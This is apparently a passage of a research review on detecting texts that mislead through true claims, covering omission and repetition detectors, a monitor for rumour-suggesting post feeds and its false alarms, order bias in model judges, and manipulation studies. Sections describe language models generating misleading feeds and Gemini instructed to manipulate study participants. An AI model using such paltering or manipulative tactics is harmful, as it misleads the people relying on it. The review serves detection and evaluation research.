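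*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses a stricter rule, counting missing context as a problem only if adding it would change a claim's verdict from true to false or the reverse. The rule is sensible for extracting claims, but it would miss most half-truths. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article saying that a city's spending on administration rose 20%, when most of the rise came from reclassifying the budget. Adding that explanation can leave the claim true, because the reported figure did rise, but a reader would no longer suspect waste.

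Tang, Wang and Tung tested TRACER on claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, RADAR, in which one language model argues for the claim as a politician would and another looks for missing or selective evidence as a scientist would. A third model judges the debate. RADAR has no explicit test for whether an omission matters, so it relies on the judge to decide.

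These are their F1 scores for half-truths, which combine precision and recall:

| System | Evidence | F1 for half-truths |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS, an earlier prompting method | PolitiFact's articles | 44% |
| HiSS with TRACER | PolitiFact's articles | 61% |
| RADAR | PolitiFact's articles | 61% |
| RADAR | 20 passages from a search | 57% |
| RADAR on AVeriTeC, another set of claims | open web | 24% |

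In the first three rows, a professional fact-checker had already found the missing context and the system only had to recognise it, though the input did not include the ruling. The fall to 24% on AVeriTeC suggests that these methods don't transfer well, although that dataset's closest label also covers claims with conflicting evidence. RADAR used GPT-4o mini in these tests and would probably do better with a stronger model.

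About 45% of the claims that HiSS with TRACER labeled half-true had a different rating from PolitiFact. The test can't show how often the system would wrongly flag an honest writer, because PolitiFact had rated only 93 of the 2,000 test claims plainly true.

An older result looks better than any of these. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) reported an F1 of 82% across true, half-true and false claims, but its system was given one or two sentences selected from the fact-checkers' own justification for the verdict. With the full justification, it scored 72%. The system treated a sentence that neither supported nor contradicted the claim as a likely sign of hidden information, so it never had to work out which missing facts were important.

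Another approach compares an article with other coverage. OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), asks a language model to find omissions and infer the intent behind them. Its instructions say that the omissions are intentional, so the model may infer a motive even when a reporter just ran out of space. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) instead writes out the missing fact, which an editor can check.

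*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when much of the content survives. Measuring the share of facts a text retains would be simpler, but it would not show whether this has happened.

None of these methods would catch the plant version. It includes all four claims, so TRACER would class them all as presented and find nothing hidden. An evaluator could adapt Li and colleagues' method by treating the opening sentences as the preview and the complete text as the article. If the opening suggests that the plant is guilty and the whole text doesn't support that, the text has buried something important. This would turn a question about arrangement into one about omission, which existing detectors handle better. It would work only if later sentences correct the first impression and the order doesn't also mislead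 the model that reads the whole text.

### Repeated ideas

Counting repeated words is a poor way to find repeated claims. A long article about a plant may use the word "plant" 40 times and make a different claim each time. A writer can also repeat a claim without repeating its words. "The mayor knew about the leak in March" and "By spring, the head of the council was aware that water was escaping" make nearly the same accusation, but the only word they share is "the".

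A useful detector would have to link such paraphrases across the whole document. It would have to recognize that "the mayor" and "the head of the council" are the same person, compare every pair of claims, group those that mean the same, and record where the claims in each group appear. A text with 40 claims has 780 pairs. If the detector wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it would create about eight false links, and each one could merge two separate groups. The claim-level checkers that merge duplicates already do much of this work, but they discard the count that a repetition detector needs.

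Most of the research on detecting repetition comes from systems that label propaganda techniques. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) defines repetition as continuously repeating "a message or idea" to increase its acceptance, which rightly makes it a matter of meaning. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to detect propaganda in news articles, with repetition as one of 14 techniques. Systems had to find suspicious fragments in one task, and in the other they had to name the technique used in a given fragment, with the full document available. The second task suits repetition because a system can look for earlier mentions, but it relies on someone having already marked the fragment as propaganda.

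In SemEval-2023 Task 3, systems had to label each paragraph with any of 23 persuasion techniques, in nine languages. *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) describes the winner, a multilingual model that came first in six of the languages. The ranking covers all 23 techniques together, so it gives little evidence of how well the model detects repetition. A system can do well overall by recognising loaded words, which are visible within a sentence, and still miss an idea repeated three paragraphs later.

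More recent work has not filled the gap. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus on six of an older set of 18 techniques, including loaded language, doubt and exaggeration. None of them beat a smaller model trained for the task, though all three are now several generations old. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) left out repetition because its detector reads one sentence at a time. Judging whole sentences instead of marking exact phrases helped raise the detector's F1 from 30% to 82%, but that score does not cover repetition, so a developer who adopted the detector would need a separate check for it.

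### Repetition that helps readers

Even a perfect paraphrase detector would flag much good writing. A long report states its main finding in the summary, the body and the conclusion. A medicine leaflet may warn against alcohol on the front, beside the dose and in the list of side effects, because people who skip one section may read another. Since the second mention of a statement seems to add the most to its perceived truth, a limit of, say, five mentions would still let a manipulator benefit from repetition, and it could flag a leaflet that repeats a warning more often.

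Comparing a text with others of its kind would help an evaluator judge its repetition. If most medicine leaflets give their main warning three times, one that gives it four times is unremarkable, but one that gives its main benefit ten times would stand out. The evaluator should also check whether the evidence supports the repeated idea and whether the repetition helps the reader. Repeating a warning beside the dose helps because it reaches someone about to take the medicine, whereas repeating "after the plant opened" in the plant version doesn't help the reader.

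## Can a checker test the conclusion that a text leaves its reader to draw?

Readers of the plant version can finish it blaming the plant, although no sentence in it does. A checker could set the order of the sentences aside and test that accusation directly:

1. Identify the implied conclusion, here "the plant made the residents ill".
2. List the facts that the text states.
3. Ask whether those facts establish the conclusion.

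The plant version fails this test because its only evidence against the plant is a date and a location. The half-truth that stops after mentioning the plant and the illness also fails. The checker doesn't have to find the missing restaurant first, which an omission detector would need to do.

The word "establish" sets too high a standard if the checker applies it strictly. The four facts don't establish that the restaurant made people ill either, so a strict checker would reject both versions instead of comparing how well the facts support each conclusion. It would also flag most advocacy, honest or not, because few persuasive texts argue for something that follows with certainty from their facts.

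A strict test can also pass sentences that mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) collects conclusions that follow logically from a true premise but lead people to infer something the premise doesn't support. Sentences with "or" can do this: if the restaurant's kitchen contained bacteria, it follows that "the kitchen or the plant contained bacteria", but a reader would think the inspectors suspected both. The checker therefore has to test what readers infer from a sentence as well as what it literally says. Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a limit on formal methods, though a less serious one for arithmetic. They cite VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

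### Rumours suggested by true posts

The largest tests of this kind of misleading text come from one research group, based mainly at the University of Liverpool. The group published *Lying with Truths* in January 2026, and the paper appeared in July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading language-technology conference. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with new experiments and a detector.

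The researchers used Twitter posts about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French newspaper Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. They took 4,950 pieces of evidence from conversations labelled as true or free of rumour in an existing dataset, along with 1,090 rumours labelled false or unverified. For each rumour, language models chose true material about the event and turned it into a short feed of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it. A model also checked each post against the source records. The feeds therefore mislead through selection, wording and arrangement together.

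Fourteen language models then acted as readers. Each read a feed without being told the rumour and gave its interpretation of the central claim, its reasons and its confidence. The researchers then revealed the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. Every model did this five times per rumour.

One Charlie Hebdo feed placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A reader model inferred that he was the first victim, but the attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. In a feed about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared among posts about hostages, and the model inferred that this was the number of hostages.

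Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The researchers also tried two ways of catching the errors:

| Who decided | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Individual models | 42.4% to 91.5%, depending on the model |
| Majority vote of five readers | 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models |
| A reviewing model that saw the posts and all five readers' reports | 57.7% to 69.5%, depending on the group of models |

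Review helped little, even though the reviewer had the original evidence. The five reports all drew on the same feed, so their agreement added no new evidence about the rumour. The reviewer was a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and a stronger one might have done better. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest of the 14 readers, accepted the fewest rumours (42.4%). The rates are good evidence about small and older models, but none of the models is among the most capable of 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

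They may also overstate what the readers believed. The question was whether the feed *supported* the rumour, and a feed written to suggest a rumour does support it in a loose sense. Some of the unverified rumours may also have been true. However, the feeds clearly had an effect. In a follow-up with 158 of the rumours, three models answered "true" in 57% to 89% of readings with the feed, compared with 6% to 20% with only the rumour and their general knowledge.

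*Lying with Truths* makes two further claims that its data support less well. It reports that models adopted the rumours with high confidence, but the confidence scores refer to each model's own central claim, which it gave before seeing the rumour. The paper also argues that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Instructions to reason step by step did raise acceptance by 3 to 7 points in the two models tested. But among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the largest accepted fewer rumours (65.9%) than the smallest (85.5%).

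### How much did the order contribute?

For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the researchers also built feeds with parts of the procedure removed:

| How the models built the feeds | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 77.0% |
| Without the sequencing step | 69.7% |
| Without feedback and revision | 63.5% |
| One model with a single prompt | 26.8% |

*Lying with Truths* treats the 7.3-point fall in the second row as confirmation that strategic ordering strengthens the manipulation. Hu and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that the prompts and the number of model calls also differed between the versions, so each comparison measures the effect of a whole procedure. The sequencing step also divided the draft into short posts and included its own revisions, either of which could account for part of the 7.3 points.

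Neither study tested the effect of order by shuffling the finished posts. Readers still accepted 69.7% of rumours without the sequencing step, so selection and wording probably explain most of the acceptance. Because all the readers were models, we can't tell from the experiment how much the order would have influenced people.

### Why influence is a poor warning sign

*Lying with Truths* suggested that a detector might watch for sudden jumps in a model's belief as it reads. Hu and colleagues later tested signals of this kind. They began with a model's *belief margin*:

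*m* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer "true". The *pull* of a post is the margin after the model reads only that post, minus the margin before it reads anything. If one post raises *p* from 20% to 50%, the margin goes from −1.39 to 0, and the pull is 1.39. The researchers called the standard deviation of the pulls within a feed its *dispersion*. A feed has a high dispersion when one or two posts account for most of the persuasive effect.

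At first this looked promising. Dispersion separated 223 misleading feeds from 464 feeds of ordinary reporting with an AUC of 72%, compared with 55% for the model's belief after reading the whole feed. Pull also identified posts that influenced the verdict. Deleting the post with the strongest pull reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% for deleting another post at random.

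But a post can matter because it is good evidence. To separate the two cases, the researchers built artificial worlds and gave a program every relation in them, such as which event came first or which place lay inside another. The program could then determine whether a given set of facts established a conclusion. The researchers used the same procedure to write feeds for conclusions that the facts established and for those they didn't.

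Dispersion failed this test. Its AUC for distinguishing misleading feeds from well-supported ones was 28%, 41% and 51% for the three models tested. An AUC below 50% means that the well-supported feeds tended to look more suspect than the misleading ones.

Comparing misleading feeds only with short lists of randomly chosen facts could easily have hidden the failure, because dispersion told the two apart with an AUC of 90% to 100%. It was mostly detecting the difference between a long narrative and a short list. A threshold that flagged 10% of the short lists also flagged 81% to 100% of the sound narratives.

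### How Grounded Monitor works

Hu and colleagues concluded that a detector should examine support instead of influence. Their prototype, Grounded Monitor, works in five steps:

1. It receives a feed and the conclusion to test.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each post one of four labels. The post *establishes* the conclusion if its being accurate would make the conclusion necessarily true. It *suggests* the conclusion if it makes it plausible but another premise is needed. Otherwise it *undermines* the conclusion or is *irrelevant* to it.
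3. A formula measures how strongly the feed promotes the conclusion.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the promotion is strong and no post establishes the conclusion.
5. After an alarm, the model reading the feed receives a warning that the posts suggest the conclusion without establishing it.

For a feed of *n* posts, of which *e* establish the conclusion, *s* suggest it and *u* undermine it, the promotion score is

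(*e* + *s* − *u*) / (*n*/2, rounded up)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The alarm needs a score of at least 0.5 and *e* = 0.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the conclusion "The airport has closed". Suppose five of a feed's seven posts describe delayed flights and stranded passengers, one mentions a plane that has just landed, and one is about the weather elsewhere. The score is (0 + 5 − 1) / 4 = 1, and the monitor raises an alarm. If one post instead quoted an official notice of the closure, that post would establish the conclusion and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

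The monitor's logic comes from *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that records what each claim in a conversation depends on. When a speaker withdraws a claim, the program finds every conclusion that has lost its support. Grounded Monitor uses the same method to withdraw all the assumptions that posts merely suggest, then checks whether the conclusion still has support. With only one conclusion to test, this is equivalent to checking whether any post has the label "establishes".

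None of these steps uses the order of the posts. The labelling model uses earlier posts only to resolve words such as "he", and the formula only counts labels, so shuffling a feed should leave the alarm unchanged. Repetition does affect the alarm, usually in the right direction, because each restated hint adds another suggestive post.

The story of the plant and the restaurant shows what the formula can do to an honest text. These are reasonable labels for the four sentences if the monitor treats each as a post:

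| Sentence | Conclusion: the plant did it | Conclusion: the restaurant did it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant opened | suggests | undermines |
| Residents fell ill | suggests | irrelevant |
| All had eaten at the restaurant | undermines | suggests |
| Inspectors found bacteria | undermines | suggests |
| Promotion score | (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 | (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Alarm | no | yes |

With these labels, the monitor would flag the restaurant version but not the plant version. The plant version passes because it includes evidence against its own conclusion, and the formula gives that evidence full weight even though the writer buried it at the end. A different labelling model might label the meal and the bacteria as irrelevant to the plant. The plant conclusion would then score 1, and the monitor would flag both versions.

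### How many alarms would be false?

The monitor flagged 144 of 158 misleading feeds of the kind it was designed to detect, or 91.1%. The researchers also built 158 comparison feeds from random posts about the same events, in chronological order, and tested them against the same rumours. The monitor flagged seven of these, or 4.4%.

Because half of these feeds were misleading, 95% of the alarms were correct. Most real collections would contain far fewer. Suppose that 100 feeds in 10,000 are misleading:

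- The monitor flags about 91 of the 100 misleading feeds.
- It also flags 4.4% of the other 9,900, or about 436.
- Of the 527 alarms, 91 are correct, which is about 17%.

Seven false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With the usual margin of error, the rate could be from about 2% to 9%, so the share of alarms that are correct could be from about 9% to 30%. Even 17% might be useful to an editor who can review every flagged feed, but it would be too low for a system that hides or labels posts automatically.

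The chronological feeds were also an easy comparison. Random posts about an event are seldom relevant to a particular rumour, and their average promotion score was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the misleading feeds. The promotion score alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 98%. The monitor hardly needed to judge support, because almost every feed that promoted the rumour was misleading.

Honest persuasive writing promotes its conclusions too. Hu and colleagues therefore used the same procedure to build 80 feeds around true conclusions. Their average promotion score was 0.89, practically the same as that of the misleading feeds, so the monitor could tell the groups apart only by searching for an establishing post. It found one in 38.8% of the feeds with true conclusions and 6.3% of the misleading ones.

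Of the 80 feeds with true conclusions, 49 had no post that established the conclusion. The alarm also requires a promotion score of at least 0.5. The researchers don't report how many of the 49 met that threshold, but the 80 feeds averaged 0.89, so at most 17 can have scored below it. Between 32 and 49 feeds therefore set off the alarm, a false-positive rate of 40% to 61%. The true rate is probably near the top of that range, because only four of the 148 misleading feeds without an establishing post scored below 0.5.

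If one in 100 such persuasive feeds were misleading, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. An evaluator who flagged feeds at random would do only slightly worse, at 1%.

Some of these alarms may be fair criticism, since a feed can argue badly for something that happens to be true. Others are unfair to writers whose evidence works only in combination. Under the monitor's rules, a post merely suggests a conclusion if proving that conclusion also requires other posts. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane that descended rapidly. Two altitude readings from the same aircraft at different times could establish this, but neither could alone.

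Persuasive texts often rely on evidence of this kind, but the experiment contains little of it. Three-quarters of the rumours and 90% of the true conclusions were single facts, such as a number of deaths, which one post can state. Only eight of the true conclusions were interpretations, and the monitor found a post that established the conclusion in two of those cases.

Hu and colleagues propose an extended monitor that would list the premises a conclusion needs, trace each one to a post and check the steps between them. *Grounded Continuation*'s map of dependencies could store such a chain. It has done well in tests on revising beliefs and updating facts, but those tests don't involve judging whether several true statements jointly support an interpretation.

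### The warning and the "uncertain" option

The researchers also tested whether the monitor's warnings improved the decisions of four reader models. They scored a decision as correct if the model accepted a true conclusion or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on feeds that the researchers had regenerated with fictional people and places.

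However, the monitor introduced both a warning and a new answer option. The models could previously answer only "true" or "false", but with the monitor they could also answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour. Hu and colleagues did not test the warning and the new option separately, and they describe the gain as a combined effect. A model that doubted a feed might have chosen "uncertain" without any warning. The warning also instructed the models to give that answer if the posts merely suggested the conclusion.

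The scoring also rewards caution. With 158 rumours and 80 true conclusions, a model that accepted no conclusions would be right 158 times out of 238, or 66.4%. The four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, only 2 to 10 points higher, and all four scored lower on the feeds with real names. Testing the "uncertain" option without warnings, and then with warnings placed at random, would show how much the monitor's judgement contributes.

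A related defence has the same problem. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an analyst model infer the deceptive intent behind a set of evidence and warn another model about it. The warnings consistently reduced the second model's belief in false claims. But every claim in their benchmark was false and supported by fabricated evidence, so suspicion was always justified. Their results don't show how such an analyst would treat an honest writer, or a dishonest one who used only true statements.

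### Finding the implied conclusion

Grounded Monitor receives the conclusion it has to test, but someone checking an unfamiliar article must first work out what conclusion it implies. Most tools for extracting claims deliberately leave out implied conclusions. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs a model to copy claims exactly as written, without interpreting them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the summaries that Google shows above its search results, extracts only what the text explicitly supports. Claimify, the method introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, extracts a claim only when it can be interpreted with confidence.

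These rules prevent a checker from blaming writers for things they never wrote. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues, 2025) reports that models extracting the main claim from social media posts sometimes added content that wasn't there. A tool that looks for implied conclusions has to add content, so it needs a way to tell a reasonable inference from an invention.

Several recent projects have a model state what a text implies. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) first asks a model for the single most likely implicature of a post about a social group, then for the inferences that follow from it. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) has a model describe the position that a political tweet conveys indirectly, including through selective framing, and then groups tweets that convey the same position. Grouping the hints in a long article this way could show that several differently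 worded ones all point to the plant.

The evidence on how well models infer unstated conclusions is mixed. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' inferences with those of crowdworkers. People agreed with most of what the models inferred but consistently added more. The models were more cautious than people about texts rich in social context. This is worrying for a detector, because it can't test an implied accusation that the model fails to infer.

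Training on suitable examples can help a checker identify what a text implies. In *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025), three models trained only on texts that state facts outright scored between 0.58 and 0.72 on one measure when extracting facts that a biography implied. After training on both explicit and implicit texts, they scored between 0.91 and 0.93. But a database can supply the correct answer for an implied biographical fact, while two careful readers may disagree about what an article insinuates.

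High accuracy on posts in general doesn't show that a model can find implied claims either. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), a researcher judged that 87% to 88% of the claims a model had matched to tweets appeared in them. A model could reach that figure on stated claims alone and still miss most of the implied ones.

Finding the conclusion may not be enough, because the weak point is often an unstated premise. The plant version needs a premise such as "something from the plant reached the residents". *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Most of these omissions are harmless, since speakers leave out what everyone already accepts. But the paper cites research suggesting that speakers also avoid stating reasons they know to be weak. A checker that named the missing premise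 would give an editor a specific claim to verify.

Each added step brings its own errors. If an extractor found the right conclusion in 80% of misleading texts and the monitor then flagged 91% of those, the combined system would catch about 73%. The extractor could propose several conclusions per text to miss the right one less often, but each extra conclusion would add a chance of a false alarm. With five conclusions, each carrying an independent 4.4% risk, the system would wrongly flag about 20% of sound texts.

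The Liverpool experiments offer a possible starting point, because every reader model generated its own central claim before receiving the rumour. A checker could collect such claims from several reader models and test the most common ones. The published acceptance rates use only the later verdicts, so they don't show how often the models produced the rumour unprompted. Comparing the models' claims with the rumours would give a first estimate of how often this method finds the right conclusion.

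## Can people or models who read the whole text judge its arrangement?

A *whole-text judge* is a person or a language model that rates a complete text instead of its separate claims. Such a judge can see the order of the claims, how much space each one gets and which ones the writer repeats, all of which a claim-level checker discards. On MontageLie's reordered stories, models that read the whole text did about as well as a checker designed to compare sequences.

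But a judge who reads the whole text is also exposed to its arrangement. Someone who finishes the plant version convinced that the plant is guilty will see nothing wrong with a text that points to the plant. A judge unaffected by the order would avoid this mistake, but couldn't use their own reaction to tell how the text affects other readers.

### Position bias in model judges

Developers often show a language model two texts and ask which is better. Many models have a *position bias*, meaning they favour a text because it comes first or second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), most of GPT-4o mini's votes went to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions (72%). For GPT-4.1 mini, this happened on 17 questions (59%), which could be chance.

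*BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite bias in GPT-4o mini when the model compared summaries. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table covers the pairs on which its verdict depended on the order:

| Judge | Pairs | Chose the first text both times | Chose the second text both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 8% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 27% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 0.1% | 87% |

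Since the same model can favor the first text in one task and the second in another, an evaluator can't correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment. The bias can also be small. In 15,000 rankings of five answers for *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the winning answer appeared in each position between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge.

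The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. This is a problem for comparing arrangements, because two versions of a text that make the same claims differ in little else. Having the judge rate one text at a time doesn't solve the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the instructions list the possible scores or the criteria can also bias the rating.

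### Sensitivity to the order of evidence

A judge of a single text also has to cope with the order of the evidence inside it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagree, for instance about where something is. In 300 closely matched scenarios, they measured how far a change in the order of presentation alone shifted the share of answers that favoured one of the two sides:

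| Model | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −43.7 |

Order pushed some models in opposite directions. It hardly affected three of them, which is encouraging for evaluators who can afford the best models. However, these scenarios set out a plain disagreement between sources, and a model that handles them well may still be influenced by the order of a fluent argument.

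Other recent experiments found that whatever comes first has more influence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the same piece of evidence in four positions among nine neutral pieces. In four models, that evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One document was an official guideline and the other a more recent team update. Simply swapping the documents would not show whether the model chose "Waterfall" because of its source or because it prefers that word. Fitch therefore also swapped which document recommended which word, making four versions of each test. If *e* is the model's preference for "Waterfall" in log-odds, the effect of position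 is

position effect = (*e*₁ + *e*₄ − *e*₂ − *e*₃) / 4

where "Waterfall" comes second in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3. A negative result means that the model favours the first document. "Waterfall" is the more recent recommendation in one version of each pair, so the effects of recency and of the word itself cancel out.

The model favoured the first document in all ten wordings that Fitch tried, but the size of the effect varied fivefold, from −0.172 to −0.884. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by about 1.4 in the wording with the weakest effect and 5.9 in the one with the strongest. A position bias measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same judge's bias with another. When the documents' wording stressed their sources, the effect of the source was about four times that of position, so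 a judge might rate the plant version differently if it carried the heading "Health department notice".

### True and false statements in MisleadQA

Judges of persuasive text often have to weigh a misleading statement against a correct one. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions, each of which let the model answer that it had insufficient information. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, there would be three short contexts:

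- The correct context gives the wage on that date.
- The out-of-scope context truthfully gives the wage on 1 January 2016.
- The false context gives the 2016 wage as the wage in 2015.

Both misleading contexts point to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any context, so a wrong answer showed that the context had misled it. These are the average shares of questions on which the models were misled:

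| What the model read | True but out-of-scope context | False context |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading context alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct context, then misleading | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading context, then correct | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The bottom two rows differ only in arrangement. Putting the false context first misled the models nearly ten times as often, and all six models showed the effect. But the questions came before the contexts, so the first context was also the closest to the question. Wang and colleagues point out that they can't separate the advantage of coming first from the advantage of being close.

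Order made less than one percentage point of difference when the misleading context was true, and that difference could be due to chance. A text that palters contains only true claims, so this small difference is probably more relevant to it than the jump from 3.9% to 38.1%. But the correct context stated the answer outright, so the models had nothing to weigh up. No sentence in the plant version states what made the residents ill, and order may matter more when a judge has to infer the cause.

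### Experts and annotators

Order can also affect the judgements of people who assess texts for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying the order of the cases. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as the comparison groups'. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, though they probably already knew both the principles and the types of case. The participants judged each dilemma as it came, and Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial suggests that judging step by step strengthens order effects, so an expert who reads a whole article and rates it once may be less vulnerable.

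Annotators also disagree about what manipulation is. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa or, for more than two annotators, Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale. For *MentalManip* (2024), 17 annotators judged whether dialogues contained mental manipulation, and their kappa was 0.60. If half the dialogues were manipulative, that kappa would mean that two annotators agreed on about 80% of them. Min and colleagues' annotators agreed more often about single facts.

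Results from other datasets are similar. In *CLAIM* (2025), which covers courtroom dialogues, kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who was manipulating. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports 0.43 for a harder task, in which five annotators chose among 11 methods of manipulation and "none". The annotators for *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) reached 0.52, and they could be confident even when they disagreed, so an annotator's certainty is a poor reason to trust a label.

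All four datasets consist of conversations, where manipulation often takes the form of guilt or intimidation. Nobody appears to have measured how well people agree on whether the order of a text's true claims is misleading. Agreement could well be lower than in these datasets, because annotators can't highlight the order of claims the way they can highlight a threat.

### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

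AI companies now evaluate manipulation partly by counting tactics and partly by measuring their effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did both for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. It reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

They define harmful manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. This adds intent to the "bypassing reason" criterion. They also separate harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to manipulate another person, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is bad for the person.

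Each experiment had the same basic procedure:

1. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for instance on whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition.
2. A third of them read cards that mostly argued for one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal.
3. For half of the conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
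4. Participants rated their opinion again, and then had the chance to act on it.

People who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of 50. People who were neutral or already agreed counted as having a stronger belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who began at 40 had to reach 20 or lower.

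To measure behaviour, the researchers asked participants for one commitment in principle and one involving money. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake extra money on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the organisations, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

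These are the shares of participants who changed sides, among those who started on the opposite side:

| | Cards | Model with only a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 34% of the card readers were willing to sign the policy petition, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that talked to the model. Donations didn't differ significantly. In the finance experiment, 52% of card readers staked extra money, compared with 60% and 62% in the other two groups. The health experiments found no significant effect on behaviour. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so tests in one country don't reliably predict results in another.

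None of these figures isolates the effect of arrangement. The cards and the model both gave one-sided information, which is a matter of selection. The conversations also differed from the cards in wording, order and the chance to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues call the outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed sides for a good reason.

### Counting manipulative cues

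To measure the process, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", or blaming and disparaging a group
- making people doubt their surroundings, including institutions and the media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

None of the eight cues concerns the order or repetition of claims. Emphasis appears only as part of other cues. Maligning includes exaggerating one group's role in a bad outcome while playing down other causes, and false urgency involves stressing a deadline. The maligning cue could cover a text that overstates the plant's role, but the plant version never explicitly blames anyone, so a judge looking for these cues would probably find none.

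Participants rated how repetitive the model was, though the researchers did not count repetition as manipulation. The ratings had no clear link with how persuasive the model was. Participants found it most repetitive in the health experiments, where it was least persuasive, but they also found it more repetitive in finance than in public policy, even though it was more persuasive in finance.

A language model counted the cues, and only in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a goal.

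In the validation, the counting model's accuracy depended heavily on the difficulty of the examples. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. The researchers also collected a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged. On these, the new version agreed with two human labellers only 57.3% of the time.

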